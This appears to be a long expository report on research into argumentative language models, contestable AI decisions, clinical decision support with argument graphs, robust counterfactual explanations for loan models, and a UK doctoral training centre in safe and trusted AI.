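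Freedman and colleagues begin their paper with a stricter standard, that a faithful explanation of a language model's output reflects the model's "reasoning" and knowledge. ArgLLMs have not met this standard. The experiments show only that verdicts computed from the graph are reasonably accurate, and the drop in accuracy with a neutral start suggests that the arguments leave out part of what the model knows. It is fairer to say that an ArgLLM has a transparent part and an opaque part, and that its explanations are faithful to the transparent part.

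Some extensions make more of the decision process opaque. ARGORA also uses a language model to judge the debate without seeing the graph. If this judge's verdict differs from the graph's and its confidence is high enough, the program searches for a single link whose removal would make the two verdicts match, and may change its decision to the judge's. The altered graph still produces the final answer, but the program chose the alteration to match a judgement that the graph does not explain.

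An experiment could measure how often the graphs omit something that influenced the verdict. Researchers would add a detail that should not matter, such as an applicant's name or a remark that the user believes the claim, and record how often the verdict changes. They would then count how many of those cases include an argument that mentions the detail. If the name shifts the scores but never appears in an argument, the explanation is missing a cause. Running the same test on chain-of-thought would show whether the graphs reveal more of these influences than chain-of-thought does or hide them in the scores.

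Researchers could also test whether a score measures the quality of an argument or just the model's confidence in the claim, since a model that is already confident in a claim may give a high score to any argument for it. They could replace good supporting arguments with irrelevant ones and see how far the scores fall. If the scores hardly changed, the graph would be presenting the model's initial confidence as the result of weighing arguments. They could also repeat the whole procedure, because Freedman and colleagues sampled the models' outputs with some randomness. If the same claim gets quite different arguments on each run but always the same verdict, the arguments probably don't determine the verdict.

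### What the explanation costs

With one layer of arguments and an estimated starting score, an ArgLLM calls the language model five times for each claim: twice to write arguments, twice to score them and once to score the claim. Two layers take 13 calls. The estimated-confidence baseline takes one call, and chain-of-thought takes two. However, Freedman and colleagues limited each argument to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and chain-of-thought to 768, so one layer of arguments may produce less text than chain-of-thought. The program can also request the two arguments at the same time. The amount of computation becomes substantial only with larger graphs or with scoring methods that need ten samples for each argument.

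The extra calls are hard to justify by accuracy, since one layer of arguments added only 0.3 points to the accuracy of a single estimate. The second layer more than doubled the number of calls and made the best variant slightly worse. The case for ArgLLMs therefore depends on people using the graph. On the averages above, an ArgLLM would make about 21 more mistakes than chain-of-thought in every 1,000 claims, so people would have to correct at least 21 more mistakes by reading the graphs than by reading chain-of-thought. That seems achievable when an expert reviews each decision and can see that an argument is false, but not when the system runs without review. Freedman and colleagues planned to evaluate ArgLLMs with people, but the 2026 paper on ArgLLM-App describes only the software and reports no user study.

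## Contesting a decision and correcting it

An applicant who learns why a lender refused her may think the reason is a bad one. She then needs a way to object, and the lender needs a way to correct the decision. Contestability means that people can challenge an AI decision and that a justified challenge changes it in a predictable way.

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, illustrate this with a lender that follows three rules:

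- An applicant who has a job and has taken no career breaks is continuously employed.
- A continuously employed applicant gets a loan.
- Anyone else does not.

Someone can contest this system at three levels. A refused applicant can object to the refusal, whatever the reason for it. She can also object to the reasoning in her case, for example because her career break was parental leave. A regulator can object to the model as a whole because its definition of continuous employment is unfair to parents.

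The first kind of objection does not strictly need an explanation, but the other two do, and not every explanation is good enough. A method such as SHAP might show the applicant that her career break counted against her, but not that the lender treats any break as a lack of continuous employment, which is the step she wants to dispute. A counterfactual explanation ("without the break, you would have got the loan") is even less useful here, because it assumes the decision is correct and only shows what would have to be different about her. Leofante and colleagues criticise research on such explanations for ignoring the possibility that the decision is wrong.

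They conclude that a contestable system must be able to explain itself and revise its decisions, that the challenger needs grounds for the objection, and that the two need a way to communicate. They argue for using argumentation because one graph can serve all these purposes. The applicant reads the graph as an explanation and adds her objection as an attack, and the same semantics then computes the revised decision. This is a position paper and does not report on a working system, and they acknowledge that combining the existing pieces would take considerable engineering.

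### The legal right to contest

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

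The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces that article in British law with looser rules. Organisations may make most of their significant decisions about people automatically, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act provides for a right to an explanation but does not itself add a right to contest a decision. It covers significant decisions based on the output of most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

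None of these provisions requires anyone to change the model after a successful challenge. An employee may overturn one refusal while the model continues to reject other applicants for the same bad reason.

### What an ArgLLM guarantees

A user can tell an ordinary chatbot that its answer is wrong, but there is no guarantee of how the next answer will change. Freedman and colleagues define two properties that make the effect of a challenge predictable. The properties apply to graphs in which each argument has exactly one path to the claim, as in an ArgLLM. An argument is pro if its path contains an even number of attacks and con if the number is odd, so an argument that attacks an attacker of the claim is pro.

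Let $\sigma_Q(c)$ be the strength of the claim $c$ in the original graph $Q$. The first property, base score contestability, concerns a graph $Q'$ that differs from $Q$ only in that one argument $\beta$ has a higher base score:

$$\sigma_{Q'}(c) \ge \sigma_Q(c) \ \text{ if } \beta \text{ is pro}, \qquad \sigma_{Q'}(c) \le \sigma_Q(c) \ \text{ if } \beta \text{ is con}$$

The second property requires the same inequalities when $Q'$ contains an extra argument $\beta$ that is not in $Q$. Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has both properties.

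Take the claim about Kepler's works again, with its neutral start, a supporter at 0.85 and an attacker at 0.70. Suppose a user thinks that the supporting argument is weak, because being controversial is not the same as being banned, and cuts its score to 0.4. The strength falls from 0.575 to

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times (0.70 - 0.40) = 0.35$$

and the verdict changes to "false". Had the user left the scores alone and added a second attacker with a strength of 0.6, the combined attack would have been $1 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.88$. That is just enough to outweigh the supporter, and the claim would have fallen to 0.485. In a real example from the paper, an ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. Cutting that score to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

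The properties guarantee that a challenge will not move the strength in the wrong direction, but not that it will change the verdict. If the user had cut the supporter only to 0.75, the strength would have dropped to 0.525 and the verdict would have stayed the same. Under DF-QuAD, a challenge may have no effect, because a single supporter with a strength of 1 makes any other supporters irrelevant. The quadratic energy semantics satisfies stricter versions of the two properties.

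The guarantee also requires each argument to have only one path to the claim. "She has just changed jobs" might support both "her income has risen" and "her income is less secure". Raising its score would then strengthen the case both for and against the loan, and the net effect would depend on the other numbers in the graph.

### Working back from the desired result

So far the user has picked a change and watched what happened. She may instead want to know what would have to change for the decision to come out differently. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, treat this as a search problem. The user states which arguments may change and how the arguments she cares about should rank, for instance "accept" above "reject". A strength change explanation is a set of new base scores that produces this ranking. Its size is the total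 change from the old scores $\tau$ to the new scores $\delta$:

$$\|\delta\| = \sum_{x} |\delta(x) - \tau(x)|$$

The best explanation is the one with the smallest total. The same scheme can handle a threshold if one adds a fixed argument with a strength of 0.5 and requires the claim to rank no higher than that argument.

In the Kepler example, lowering the supporter by 0.15 or raising the attacker by 0.15 is just enough to reverse the verdict. If the claim's own starting score may also change, a smaller adjustment is enough. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.41, a change of only 0.09, gives $0.41 + 0.59 \times 0.15 = 0.4985$. But this is the hardest of the three changes to justify, since it implies that the claim was less likely from the outset. The smallest change is therefore not always the most reasonable, and much depends on which arguments the user may alter.

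Sometimes no solution exists. If none of the changeable arguments has a path to the arguments being ranked, changing them cannot affect the ranking. It is also impossible to reverse the order of two fixed arguments with identical attackers and supporters. Any change that helps one also helps the other, so the one with the higher base score always ranks at least as high.

Kampik and colleagues search for solutions by gradient descent. Their program nudges each changeable score, measures how far the ranking still is from the desired one, and moves the scores in the direction that reduces the error. They tested it on random layered graphs of 59 to 104 arguments. When every score could change, it found a solution for nearly every graph, but this case is easy because assigning the desired scores to the final arguments and zero to all the others solves it. When only some layers could change, it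 often failed, and a failure does not show whether a solution exists. The error measure also does not include the size of the change, so the program may return a much larger change than necessary.

A user may accept an argument as true but think the system gives it too much influence. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) therefore give each link a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument at its source. Their method calculates how sensitive the final strength is to each weight, then adjusts the weights step by step until the final strength reaches the target.

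They prove that the attainable strengths form a continuous range. For the Kepler claim, the user can get any strength from 0.15 (with no weight on the supporter) to 0.925 (with none on the attacker). The range can be much narrower. In the paper's own example, a film has a strength of 0.827 and a user thinks it should be 0.3. The film has two supporters, acting (strength 0.168) and themes (0.125), and one attacker, writing (0.02). Under the logistic semantics used there, changing the weights can move the weighted sum by at most $0.168 + 0.125 + 0.02 = 0.313$, which would lower the film's strength only to about 0.78. To get to 0.3, the user would also have to change the film's base score.

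The method always reached the target on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, taking under 1.5 seconds on average. Yin and colleagues had set each target at the midpoint of the attainable range, so the result shows that the search works when a solution exists, but not how often users want something attainable.

Letting people adjust the weights suits matters of taste, such as how much a viewer cares about acting, but a borrower can't reasonably ask a lender to ignore her debts. More generally, a program that works back from a desired verdict lists the changes that would produce it but gives no grounds for making them. An applicant can use the list to find which score to dispute, but she still has to show that the score is wrong.

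### Corrections that carry over to later cases

Changing the score in one ArgLLM graph corrects only that verdict, because the language model builds a new graph for the next claim and may repeat the mistake. A lasting correction has to change something that later decisions also use.

This is straightforward with explicit rules. The lender in the first example could add an exception for parental leave to its definition of continuous employment, and the exception would apply to every later applicant. *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025) applies the idea to models that a program has learned as structured arguments, which people can then contest. For neural networks, Leofante and colleagues point to FIND, a 2020 system for text classifiers that shows users a word cloud for each feature the network has learned. Users can disable features they consider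 irrelevant or biased, and further training adapts the network to work without them.

ArgEval does something similar for decisions that use a language model. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model first reads clinical guidelines, lists the possible treatments and builds one general graph of arguments for each. Every argument has a condition that determines when it applies. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, a 0-to-100 rating of how well patients can look after themselves.

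For a new patient, the language model only extracts facts such as age and tumour location from the case description. An ordinary program then removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet and applies DF-QuAD to the rest. If a doctor corrects an argument in the general graph, the correction affects every later patient to whom that argument applies.

The researchers used four guidelines and nine treatments. They created 360 short patient descriptions from every combination of four ages, three results of a tumour gene test, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. They included sex as a distraction, since it should not affect the treatment. They labelled each treatment for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", using rules that an oncologist had helped to write and then reviewed. This gave 3,240 labels.

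A score from 0.5 to 1 matched "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe", and 0 to 0.5 matched "not recommended". This is a lenient measure, because a score just above or below 0.5 is right for two of the three labels. One baseline was a language model that received the guidelines and the description and scored each treatment directly. The other built a new ArgLLM graph for every patient and treatment. The table gives the share of labels matched with two open-weight models, and how much text the models generated:

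| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 87.8% | 86.3% | 5.4–6.6 |
| ArgLLM graphs (4 variants) | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval (8 variants) | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.6–2.3 |

The best ArgEval variant had the highest match rate of all, but the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results, and with gpt-oss-20b no variant beat the language model alone. This variation is a serious practical problem because a hospital would have to choose a variant before it knew which one worked, and a mistake in a general graph affects every patient it applies to. Variants in which the language model estimated a treatment's starting score usually did worse than those that started at 0.5. This is the opposite of the pattern for ArgLLMs, probably because a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for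 a particular patient.

ArgEval's clearest advantage is that it generates less text. Even its longest-running variant, measured by text generated, produced less than half as much as the shortest run of the language model alone. These figures include building the graphs but not the initial list of treatments, which the ArgLLM graphs also used. The advantage would grow with more patients, because each one requires only a short extraction step.

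To test contestation, Dejl and colleagues examined the output of a middling variant with gpt-oss-20b for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. ArgEval correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it ranked a longer course and surgery, both unsuitable, above a suitable chemotherapy drug. To correct the ranking of the longer course, the researchers raised the scores of the attacking arguments in its graph slightly and lowered those of the supporting ones. For surgery, the arguments were right, but the language model had not identified them as applying to the thalamus, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of two of the facts it had to extract.

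These corrections raised the match rate across all 360 patients from 80.1% to 87.8%, or by about 250 labels. That is a large effect for changes prompted by a single case, but both corrections applied to many of the patients, since a third had tumours in the thalamus and half were 75 or older. The researchers also chose which variant and which case to correct. The corrected version matched only about three more labels than the uncorrected language model alone, so the experiment is stronger evidence that correcting one case can improve others than it is that ArgEval gives better advice. Dejl and colleagues leave studies with users for future work.

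### Who may contest, and how to catch a bad challenge

Researchers disagree about who should have the right to contest a decision. According to Leofante and colleagues, some want the people affected to do it directly, even if they know little about the subject. Others doubt that individuals can manage this alone and propose representatives or group actions. Still others have experts and regulators in mind. Leofante and colleagues add that one AI system could contest another.

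The formal properties hold for bad challenges as well as good ones, so a false supporting argument raises a claim's strength just as a true one does. Suppose a lender's graph gives a loan a starting score of 0.5, and a single attacking argument, "her debt is too high", with a strength of 0.9, lowers the loan's strength to 0.05. If the applicant may add arguments freely, she can enter the same weak point in five wordings, each with a score of 0.5. DF-QuAD combines them into a support of $1 - 0.5^5 = 0.97$, which raises the loan to 0.53 and gets it approved. Leofante and colleagues mention earlier research on detecting malicious participants in debates. They expect a contestable system to assess the grounds for a challenge, but they do not specify how.

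One obvious precaution is to prevent people from scoring the arguments they submit. The applicant could attach a payslip to her objection, and someone else would check it, merge repeated points and set the score. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose linking every argument to the passage it came from, which would make such checks easier. In their example, a doctor adds that a patient has a condition that makes a drug unsafe, which may reverse the recommendation to prescribe it. They leave open how the participants should settle disagreements, and whether inspecting and correcting the arguments takes longer than deciding without the system.

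Shared graphs need stricter control because a wrong correction in ArgEval would spread as far as a right one. They also make corrections easier to test. Before accepting a correction, a hospital could rerun the system on past patients whose correct treatment is known and have a doctor review every recommendation that changes. The test would be more convincing if it excluded the patient who prompted the correction.

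People may not accept the result of their own challenge, even when it is honest and well informed. A gradual semantics rests on the assumption that people who change their minds about the arguments should change their minds about the claim accordingly. Gorur, Rago and Toni found that people generally do not. The user who cut the supporting argument about Kepler to 0.4 may still believe that Spain banned his works, and may see the new verdict as a malfunction.

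She may be inconsistent, or she may have a further reason that is not in the graph. The program cannot determine which from the numbers, so it would have to show her the new verdict before adopting it and ask whether an argument is missing.

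## Counterfactual explanations that survive retraining

Many people who are refused a loan would rather meet the lender's conditions than contest the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives them a target, such as earning £3,000 more. But reaching the target can take months, and lenders retrain their models as new data comes in. An applicant who reaches the target may therefore be refused again under the retrained model.

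The usual way of finding counterfactuals makes this likely. For a refused applicant $x$ and a model $M$ that approves when its output is at least 0.5, the program looks for the closest input that the model would approve:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x') \ge 0.5$$

The closest counterfactual input is normally right at the model's decision boundary, so even a slight shift of the boundary can turn approval into refusal.

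Leofante and Junqi Jiang, working with Rago and Toni, applied a method from network verification to this problem. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) prove in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that a counterfactual holds for every model within a stated distance of the current one.

### A linear example

Suppose a lender approves a loan if $x_1 + x_2 - 1 \ge 0$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, both scaled between 0 and 1. An applicant at (0.4, 0.5) scores −0.1. The lender advises her to raise her income to 0.55, which would raise her score to 0.05 and get her the loan.

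This model has three parameters: two weights of 1 and a constant of −1. Suppose retraining may shift each of them by up to 0.1. In the worst case, both weights fall to 0.9 and the constant to −1.1, so her new score is

$$0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 1.1 = -0.155$$

and the lender refuses her again. As long as the inputs are not negative, no other shift gives a lower score. Advice is therefore safe if $0.9(x_1 + x_2) \ge 1.1$, which means that income and savings must add up to about 1.22. With the same savings, she would need an income of 0.72 instead of 0.55, more than twice the increase. Robust advice protects her against a second refusal, but it is harder to follow.

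It may also recommend a larger change than the new model requires. If both weights rise to 1.1 and the constant to −0.9, she scores 0.09 without changing anything. Jiang and colleagues define a stricter form of robustness that also requires every model in the set to reject the original application, but they note that it is unnecessary for many uses.

### Interval networks

Jiang and colleagues replace each weight and constant $w$ in a neural network with the interval from $w - \delta$ to $w + \delta$. This interval network represents infinitely many models and gives a range of outputs for each input. A counterfactual is robust if its whole output range is at or above 0.5.

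To find the bottom of the range, they use a mixed-integer encoding like the one verifiers use. A proof of local robustness fixes the weights and varies the input, whereas this one fixes the input and varies the weights. That could make the problem non-linear, because the varying weights in later layers multiply activations that also vary. But a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so if $v_k$ are the activations entering a unit, its input $z$ satisfies

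$$\sum_k (w_k - \delta)\,v_k + b - \delta \;\le\; z \;\le\; \sum_k (w_k + \delta)\,v_k + b + \delta$$

Both limits are linear in the activations, so a standard solver can find the lowest output that any model in the set could give.

Jiang and colleagues build this test into two search methods. MCE-R starts with the closest counterfactual and allows greater distances until one passes. RNCE searches the training data for the nearest record that passes, and will find one if it exists. Its advice is usually more plausible because it describes a person in the data, not a combination of figures that no real applicant has. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) presents a method that searches for robust counterfactuals within a region of plausible inputs.

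### How often ordinary advice fails

The experiments used four datasets: Adult (people's incomes), COMPAS, and two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. The networks had two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons each. Jiang and colleagues trained them on half of each dataset and kept the other half as new data for retraining.

They set the smaller value of $\delta$ by increasing it until all the advice for a separate validation set survived retraining. They set the larger value by measuring how far the parameters moved when they updated the network with a tenth of the new data. They then tested each method's advice on 15 retrained networks, which they trained in one of three ways: from scratch on all the data, on the original data with 1% removed, or by updating the existing network.

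The table compares the closest counterfactuals with those from MCE-R. Distance is the average change that the advice asks for:

| Dataset | Closest: still valid | Closest: distance | MCE-R, smaller δ: still valid | MCE-R, smaller δ: distance | MCE-R, larger δ: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48.5% | 0.009 | 100% | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| COMPAS | 25.6% | 0.019 | 99.8% | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 63.3% | 0.016 | 100% | 0.022 | 0.032 |
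| HELOC | 22.0% | 0.014 | 100% | 0.031 | 0.049 |

Between 37% and 78% of the closest counterfactuals failed after retraining, while almost none of the MCE-R counterfactuals did. With the smaller $\delta$, the MCE-R counterfactuals required 1.4 to 2.3 times as much change as the closest ones. With the larger $\delta$, they all survived retraining but required two to nearly six times as much change.

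Survival was near-perfect at the smaller $\delta$ partly because Jiang and colleagues had tuned that value on similar retrained networks. It also didn't require a proof, since counterfactuals from ST-CE, an earlier heuristic with no guarantee, survived in 98.7% to 100% of cases. MCE-R's advantage was finding closer counterfactuals, which were less than half as far from the original inputs as ST-CE's on Adult and HELOC.

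### Why exact checking is hard

Marzari, Leofante and colleagues prove in *Probabilistically robust counterfactual explanations under model changes* (2026) that checking this kind of robustness is NP-hard. They first announced the result in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024).

Like the proof for ordinary verification, this one turns a logic puzzle into a network. The ordinary proof can use the network's inputs as the true-or-false values. Here the input is fixed, so Marzari and colleagues store the values in the weights. For each variable in the puzzle, the network passes the constant 1 through a ReLU with a weight between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, then multiplies the result by a weight of about $1/\delta$. The output can be any number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), depending on the weights. The rest of the network checks the clauses and penalises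 values between 0 and 1. Some model in the set refuses the applicant exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Computing time was already noticeable on the small networks that Jiang and colleagues used. For 20 people, MCE-R took 1 to 19 seconds with the smaller $\delta$, but RNCE took 11 minutes on HELOC with the larger $\delta$.

### Checking a random sample of models

Marzari and colleagues propose sampling instead. Their program draws $n$ models at random from the set and accepts a counterfactual only if all of them approve it. If more than 0.5% of the models in the set would refuse, the probability that none of them appears among 1,378 draws is at most

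$$0.995^{1378} \approx 0.001$$

So if all 1,378 models approve, at least 99.5% of the set would too, with 99.9% confidence. If $n$ models are drawn and all approve, the confidence that at least a share $R$ of the set would approve is $1 - R^n$. The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the network, and each draw requires running the network only once.

The sampling test is less strict than the exact one. In the linear example, only about one model in 2,100 would refuse an applicant at (0.70, 0.5). The exact test rejects this advice because of those few models, while the sampling test would pass it about half the time. With only three parameters, the sampling test makes the change required of the applicant only slightly smaller. The reduction can be larger in a network with hundreds of parameters, because it is much rarer for all of them to shift in the harmful direction.

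The researchers compared their method with MILP-R, an exact method of the same kind as MCE-R, on 50 counterfactuals per dataset. SBA and Credit are about loans. The assumed shift is the $\delta$ for which each method tested its advice, and the observed shift is the largest change in any parameter after retraining on more data:

| Dataset | Assumed shift | Observed shift | Exact: still valid | Exact: distance | Sampling: still valid | Sampling: distance |
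|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 100% | 0.212 | 100% | 0.072 |
| no2 (air pollution) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 100% | 0.059 | 100% | 0.042 |
| SBA | 0.11 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.018 | 100% | 0.009 |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 100% | 0.031 | 94% | 0.028 |

Sampling reduced the distance by two-thirds on Diabetes and by half on SBA. On Credit, it reduced the distance by only a tenth, and 6% of the advice failed.

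Results for other methods are harder to interpret. ROAR, an earlier method for robust advice, kept only 14% to 78% of its counterfactuals valid in this comparison, but at least 99% in the one by Jiang and colleagues, where its counterfactuals required very large changes. The two comparisons used different datasets, and Jiang and colleagues used a version of ROAR that they could tune more thoroughly.

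The sampling method also works on much larger models. Marzari and colleagues applied it to TabNet, a transformer for tabular data, with 31,000 to 41,000 parameters. On average, the method took 5 to 11 seconds, compared with a few hundredths of a second or less for ordinary networks with at most 371 parameters. On versions of TabNet with up to 126,000 parameters, the time grew roughly in proportion to the model's size.

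### Whether retraining stays within the assumed distance

In all four of these experiments, retraining moved the parameters further than either method had assumed. On Credit, the observed shift was about 26 times the assumed one. Neither method's guarantee therefore applied to the retrained networks, but all the advice from the exact method remained valid.

A likely reason is that retraining rarely produces the worst case. Even the original advice in the linear example, (0.55, 0.5), fails for only about a quarter of the models in the set. In a larger network, many of the shifts cancel out, so a margin that covers the worst effect of a small shift may also cover the typical effect of a much larger one. This makes $\delta$ useful as a safety margin, but the lender then relies on experience with past retraining instead of a proof. That experience is limited here to one retrained network per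 dataset.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no realistic limit on how far the parameters move when a lender retrains from scratch, because they can end up arbitrarily far from the old ones. The guarantee is more relevant to small updates of an existing model, where a lender can measure the usual shift. The lender could also check that each new model's shift is within the limit before deploying it.

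Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places along with all their connections, many parameters change but every output stays the same. Hamman and colleagues therefore use a different definition of model change in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023). They let the parameters change by any amount, but assume that the new model's output for each input equals the old model's on average and varies little for realistic inputs. Marzari and colleagues prove that neither definition covers every change the other allows, so a guarantee under one may not hold under the other.

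Neither definition fits a lender that becomes stricter after a recession. The average output would fall, which Hamman and colleagues rule out, and the parameters might change by more than the $\delta$ the lender had chosen. *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* instead models the data changes that cause retraining, on the grounds that limits on parameters are hard to estimate. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) offers a method for any type of model and change, and lets the user set the probability that a counterfactual stays valid.

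A lender could also solve much of the problem without mathematics by promising to honour its advice for, say, six months. It would assess returning applicants with the old model and bear the risk that it was out of date.

### Paths towards a typical approved applicant

*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduces LAPACE, a method that does not require choosing a distance between models. LAPACE uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn each record into a short list of numbers, called its code, and to turn codes back into records. Training groups the codes of each class around several centres, each representing a typical member of the class.

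For a refused applicant, LAPACE moves in steps from her code to a centre for approved applicants and converts the points along the way back into records, which gives her a path of possible targets. She can aim for one just past the point of approval, or for a later one that requires more change but is more likely to survive retraining. Different centres give different paths, so she might choose between raising her income and reducing her debt. All paths to approval end at the same few centres, which keeps the advice similar for similar applicants.

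LAPACE needs only the classifier's decisions, not its weights. However, it provides no guarantees about retrained models and instead assumes that a new model will still approve typical approved applicants. The method can also fail on the current model if training goes badly, so the paper recommends checking that the classifier approves the record at each centre.

### When equally accurate models disagree

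Advice can conflict even without retraining. Networks trained from different random initial weights often reach the same accuracy but disagree about individual applicants, which is called model multiplicity. Their parameters may be far apart, so an interval network around one would not normally include the others.

Suppose a lender has three such models. Two refuse an applicant and the third approves her, so a majority vote refuses her. The first model's advice is to earn more, but the second would still refuse her if she did. The second model's advice is to pay off some debt, and the first two models would both approve her if she did. The lender should give her the second model's advice, but a vote on the decision alone does not determine which advice to give.

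*Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) proposes choosing the decision and the advice together. It builds on a method from *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)* (2023) that treats the models and their counterfactuals as arguments. A semantics like those for Dung's graphs then selects a compatible set of these arguments, so the applicant's advice works for every selected model. The paper compares four semantics. The advice is not guaranteed to work for models outside the selected set, including any the lender trains later.

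## The doctoral centre shared with King's College London

King's College London leads the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI in collaboration with Imperial. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation) is Britain's national research funding agency. Centres of this kind admit PhD students in yearly cohorts that train together while each student works on a separate project. Patrick Henriksen, who developed VeriNet and DeepSplit with Lomuscio, and Gabriel Freedman, first author on the paper that introduced ArgLLMs, both joined the centre.

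### Funding, cohorts and supervision

King's College London announced the centre on 21 February 2019 in *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*. The plan was to fund five cohorts, around 65 students in all, starting that September.

According to UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*, the £100 million supported centres at 14 universities. Partner organisations added £78 million and the universities £23 million. The funding was to train about 1,000 students over eight years. UKRI lists 16 centres, including one on AI for healthcare that Imperial leads, but does not give their individual budgets. An equal split would give each centre £6.25 million from UKRI and about 62 students, so the King's centre was probably about average in size.

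The centre reports more than £1 million of industry funding on its home page. Partners contributed an average of nearly £5 million per centre across the 16 centres, but this figure, from UKRI, may include donated staff time and equipment as well as cash.

The centre announced the size of its second cohort (2020), fourth cohort (2022) and fifth cohort (2023). For the other two, the numbers below come from its lists of 2019 students and 2021 students, which may leave out people who withdrew:

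| Year of entry | Students |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 11 |
| 2020 | 11 |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 14 |
| 2023 | 20 |

The total of 66 is almost exactly what King's had planned, although nearly a third of the students arrived in the final year.

Michael Luck of King's was the first director. According to the centre's news pages, he stepped down in 2023 before moving to the University of Sussex, and was replaced by Elizabeth Black, also of King's and previously a co-director. Toni was a co-director by 2020. Students register at the university that employs their lead supervisor, and that university awards the degree. A student whose lead supervisor is Lomuscio or Toni therefore gets an Imperial PhD, but can use the facilities of both universities.

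The PhD takes four years. The centre's *PhD programme* page describes technical courses in symbolic methods, training in ethics and responsible research, and practice in skills such as public engagement. Companies help design the programme, set problems for a group project and a hackathon, sponsor some students and offer placements. The first cohort did its group project with Royal Mail, using AI and telemetry data. In 2024 BT and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of UKRI, offered to jointly fund a student, with a possible placement at BT.

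### The bet on symbolic AI

The centre's founders chose symbolic AI as their approach to safety. Symbolic AI represents knowledge in an explicit language, such as logical rules, instead of in the weights of a neural network. King's called this "model-based" AI in 2019, and the centre now calls it "symbolic" in otherwise very similar descriptions. A model in this sense is an explicit description of a system, like the ones MCMAS checks.

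The case for the bet has two parts. People can verify an explicit model, so they can guarantee that solutions based on it are safe and correct. They can also understand it, which lets the system explain its decisions and work with its users. The founding announcement lists six research areas that serve these aims:

- verification and testing
- logic
- planning
- argumentation and dialogue
- norms and provenance (rules of conduct for AI systems, and records of where data came from)
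- human-oriented AI

Planning illustrates the reasoning. If a robot has an exact description of what each action requires and changes, a planner can produce a sequence of actions that is certain to reach the goal. As with MCMAS, the guarantee holds only if the description is accurate.

The centre defines "safe" and "trusted" less strictly than the word "guarantee" suggests. King's College London's 2019 leaflet, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, calls a system safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour". A thousand successful tests would provide some assurance, so a system can be safe in this sense without a proof. The leaflet calls a system trusted if the average user can have confidence in it and its decisions.

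The home page now defines "trustworthy" instead, and requires the user's confidence to be "well-placed". This is an improvement, because a system that gained people's confidence through plausible but unfaithful explanations would meet only the old definition.

The bet was risky because symbolic AI usually needs someone to write down the relevant knowledge. A lender can write rules about income and debt, but nobody has managed to write rules that recognise a runway in any weather or answer arbitrary questions in English. Neural networks learned to do both from data. The bet has so far failed as a prediction of how developers would build the most capable AI systems.

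It can also be read as a claim about how to check, restrict or explain systems that someone else has trained. Most of Imperial's work on neural networks, including VeriNet, shielding and ArgLLMs, fits this reading. The guarantees are narrower under this reading because they cover only what the explicit part describes.

Nandi Schoots, a student at the centre, examined its premise early on, presenting a workshop paper in February 2021 on the safety properties of inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. The learned rules are explicit but not necessarily safe.

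### From logic and neural networks to language models

A comparison of student projects gives some idea of how the bet has fared. The table combines the centre's student pages, including those for the fifth cohort and later arrivals, with the titles on its *Theses* page:

| Entry | Student | Project |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Patrick Henriksen | Verifying, training and repairing neural networks |
| 2019 | Sophia Kalanovska | Faithful explanations of image-recognition networks, initially through logical rules |
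| 2019 | Joseph Pober | Combining symbolic AI with neural networks |
| 2019 | Jazon Szabo | Reasoning about human values |
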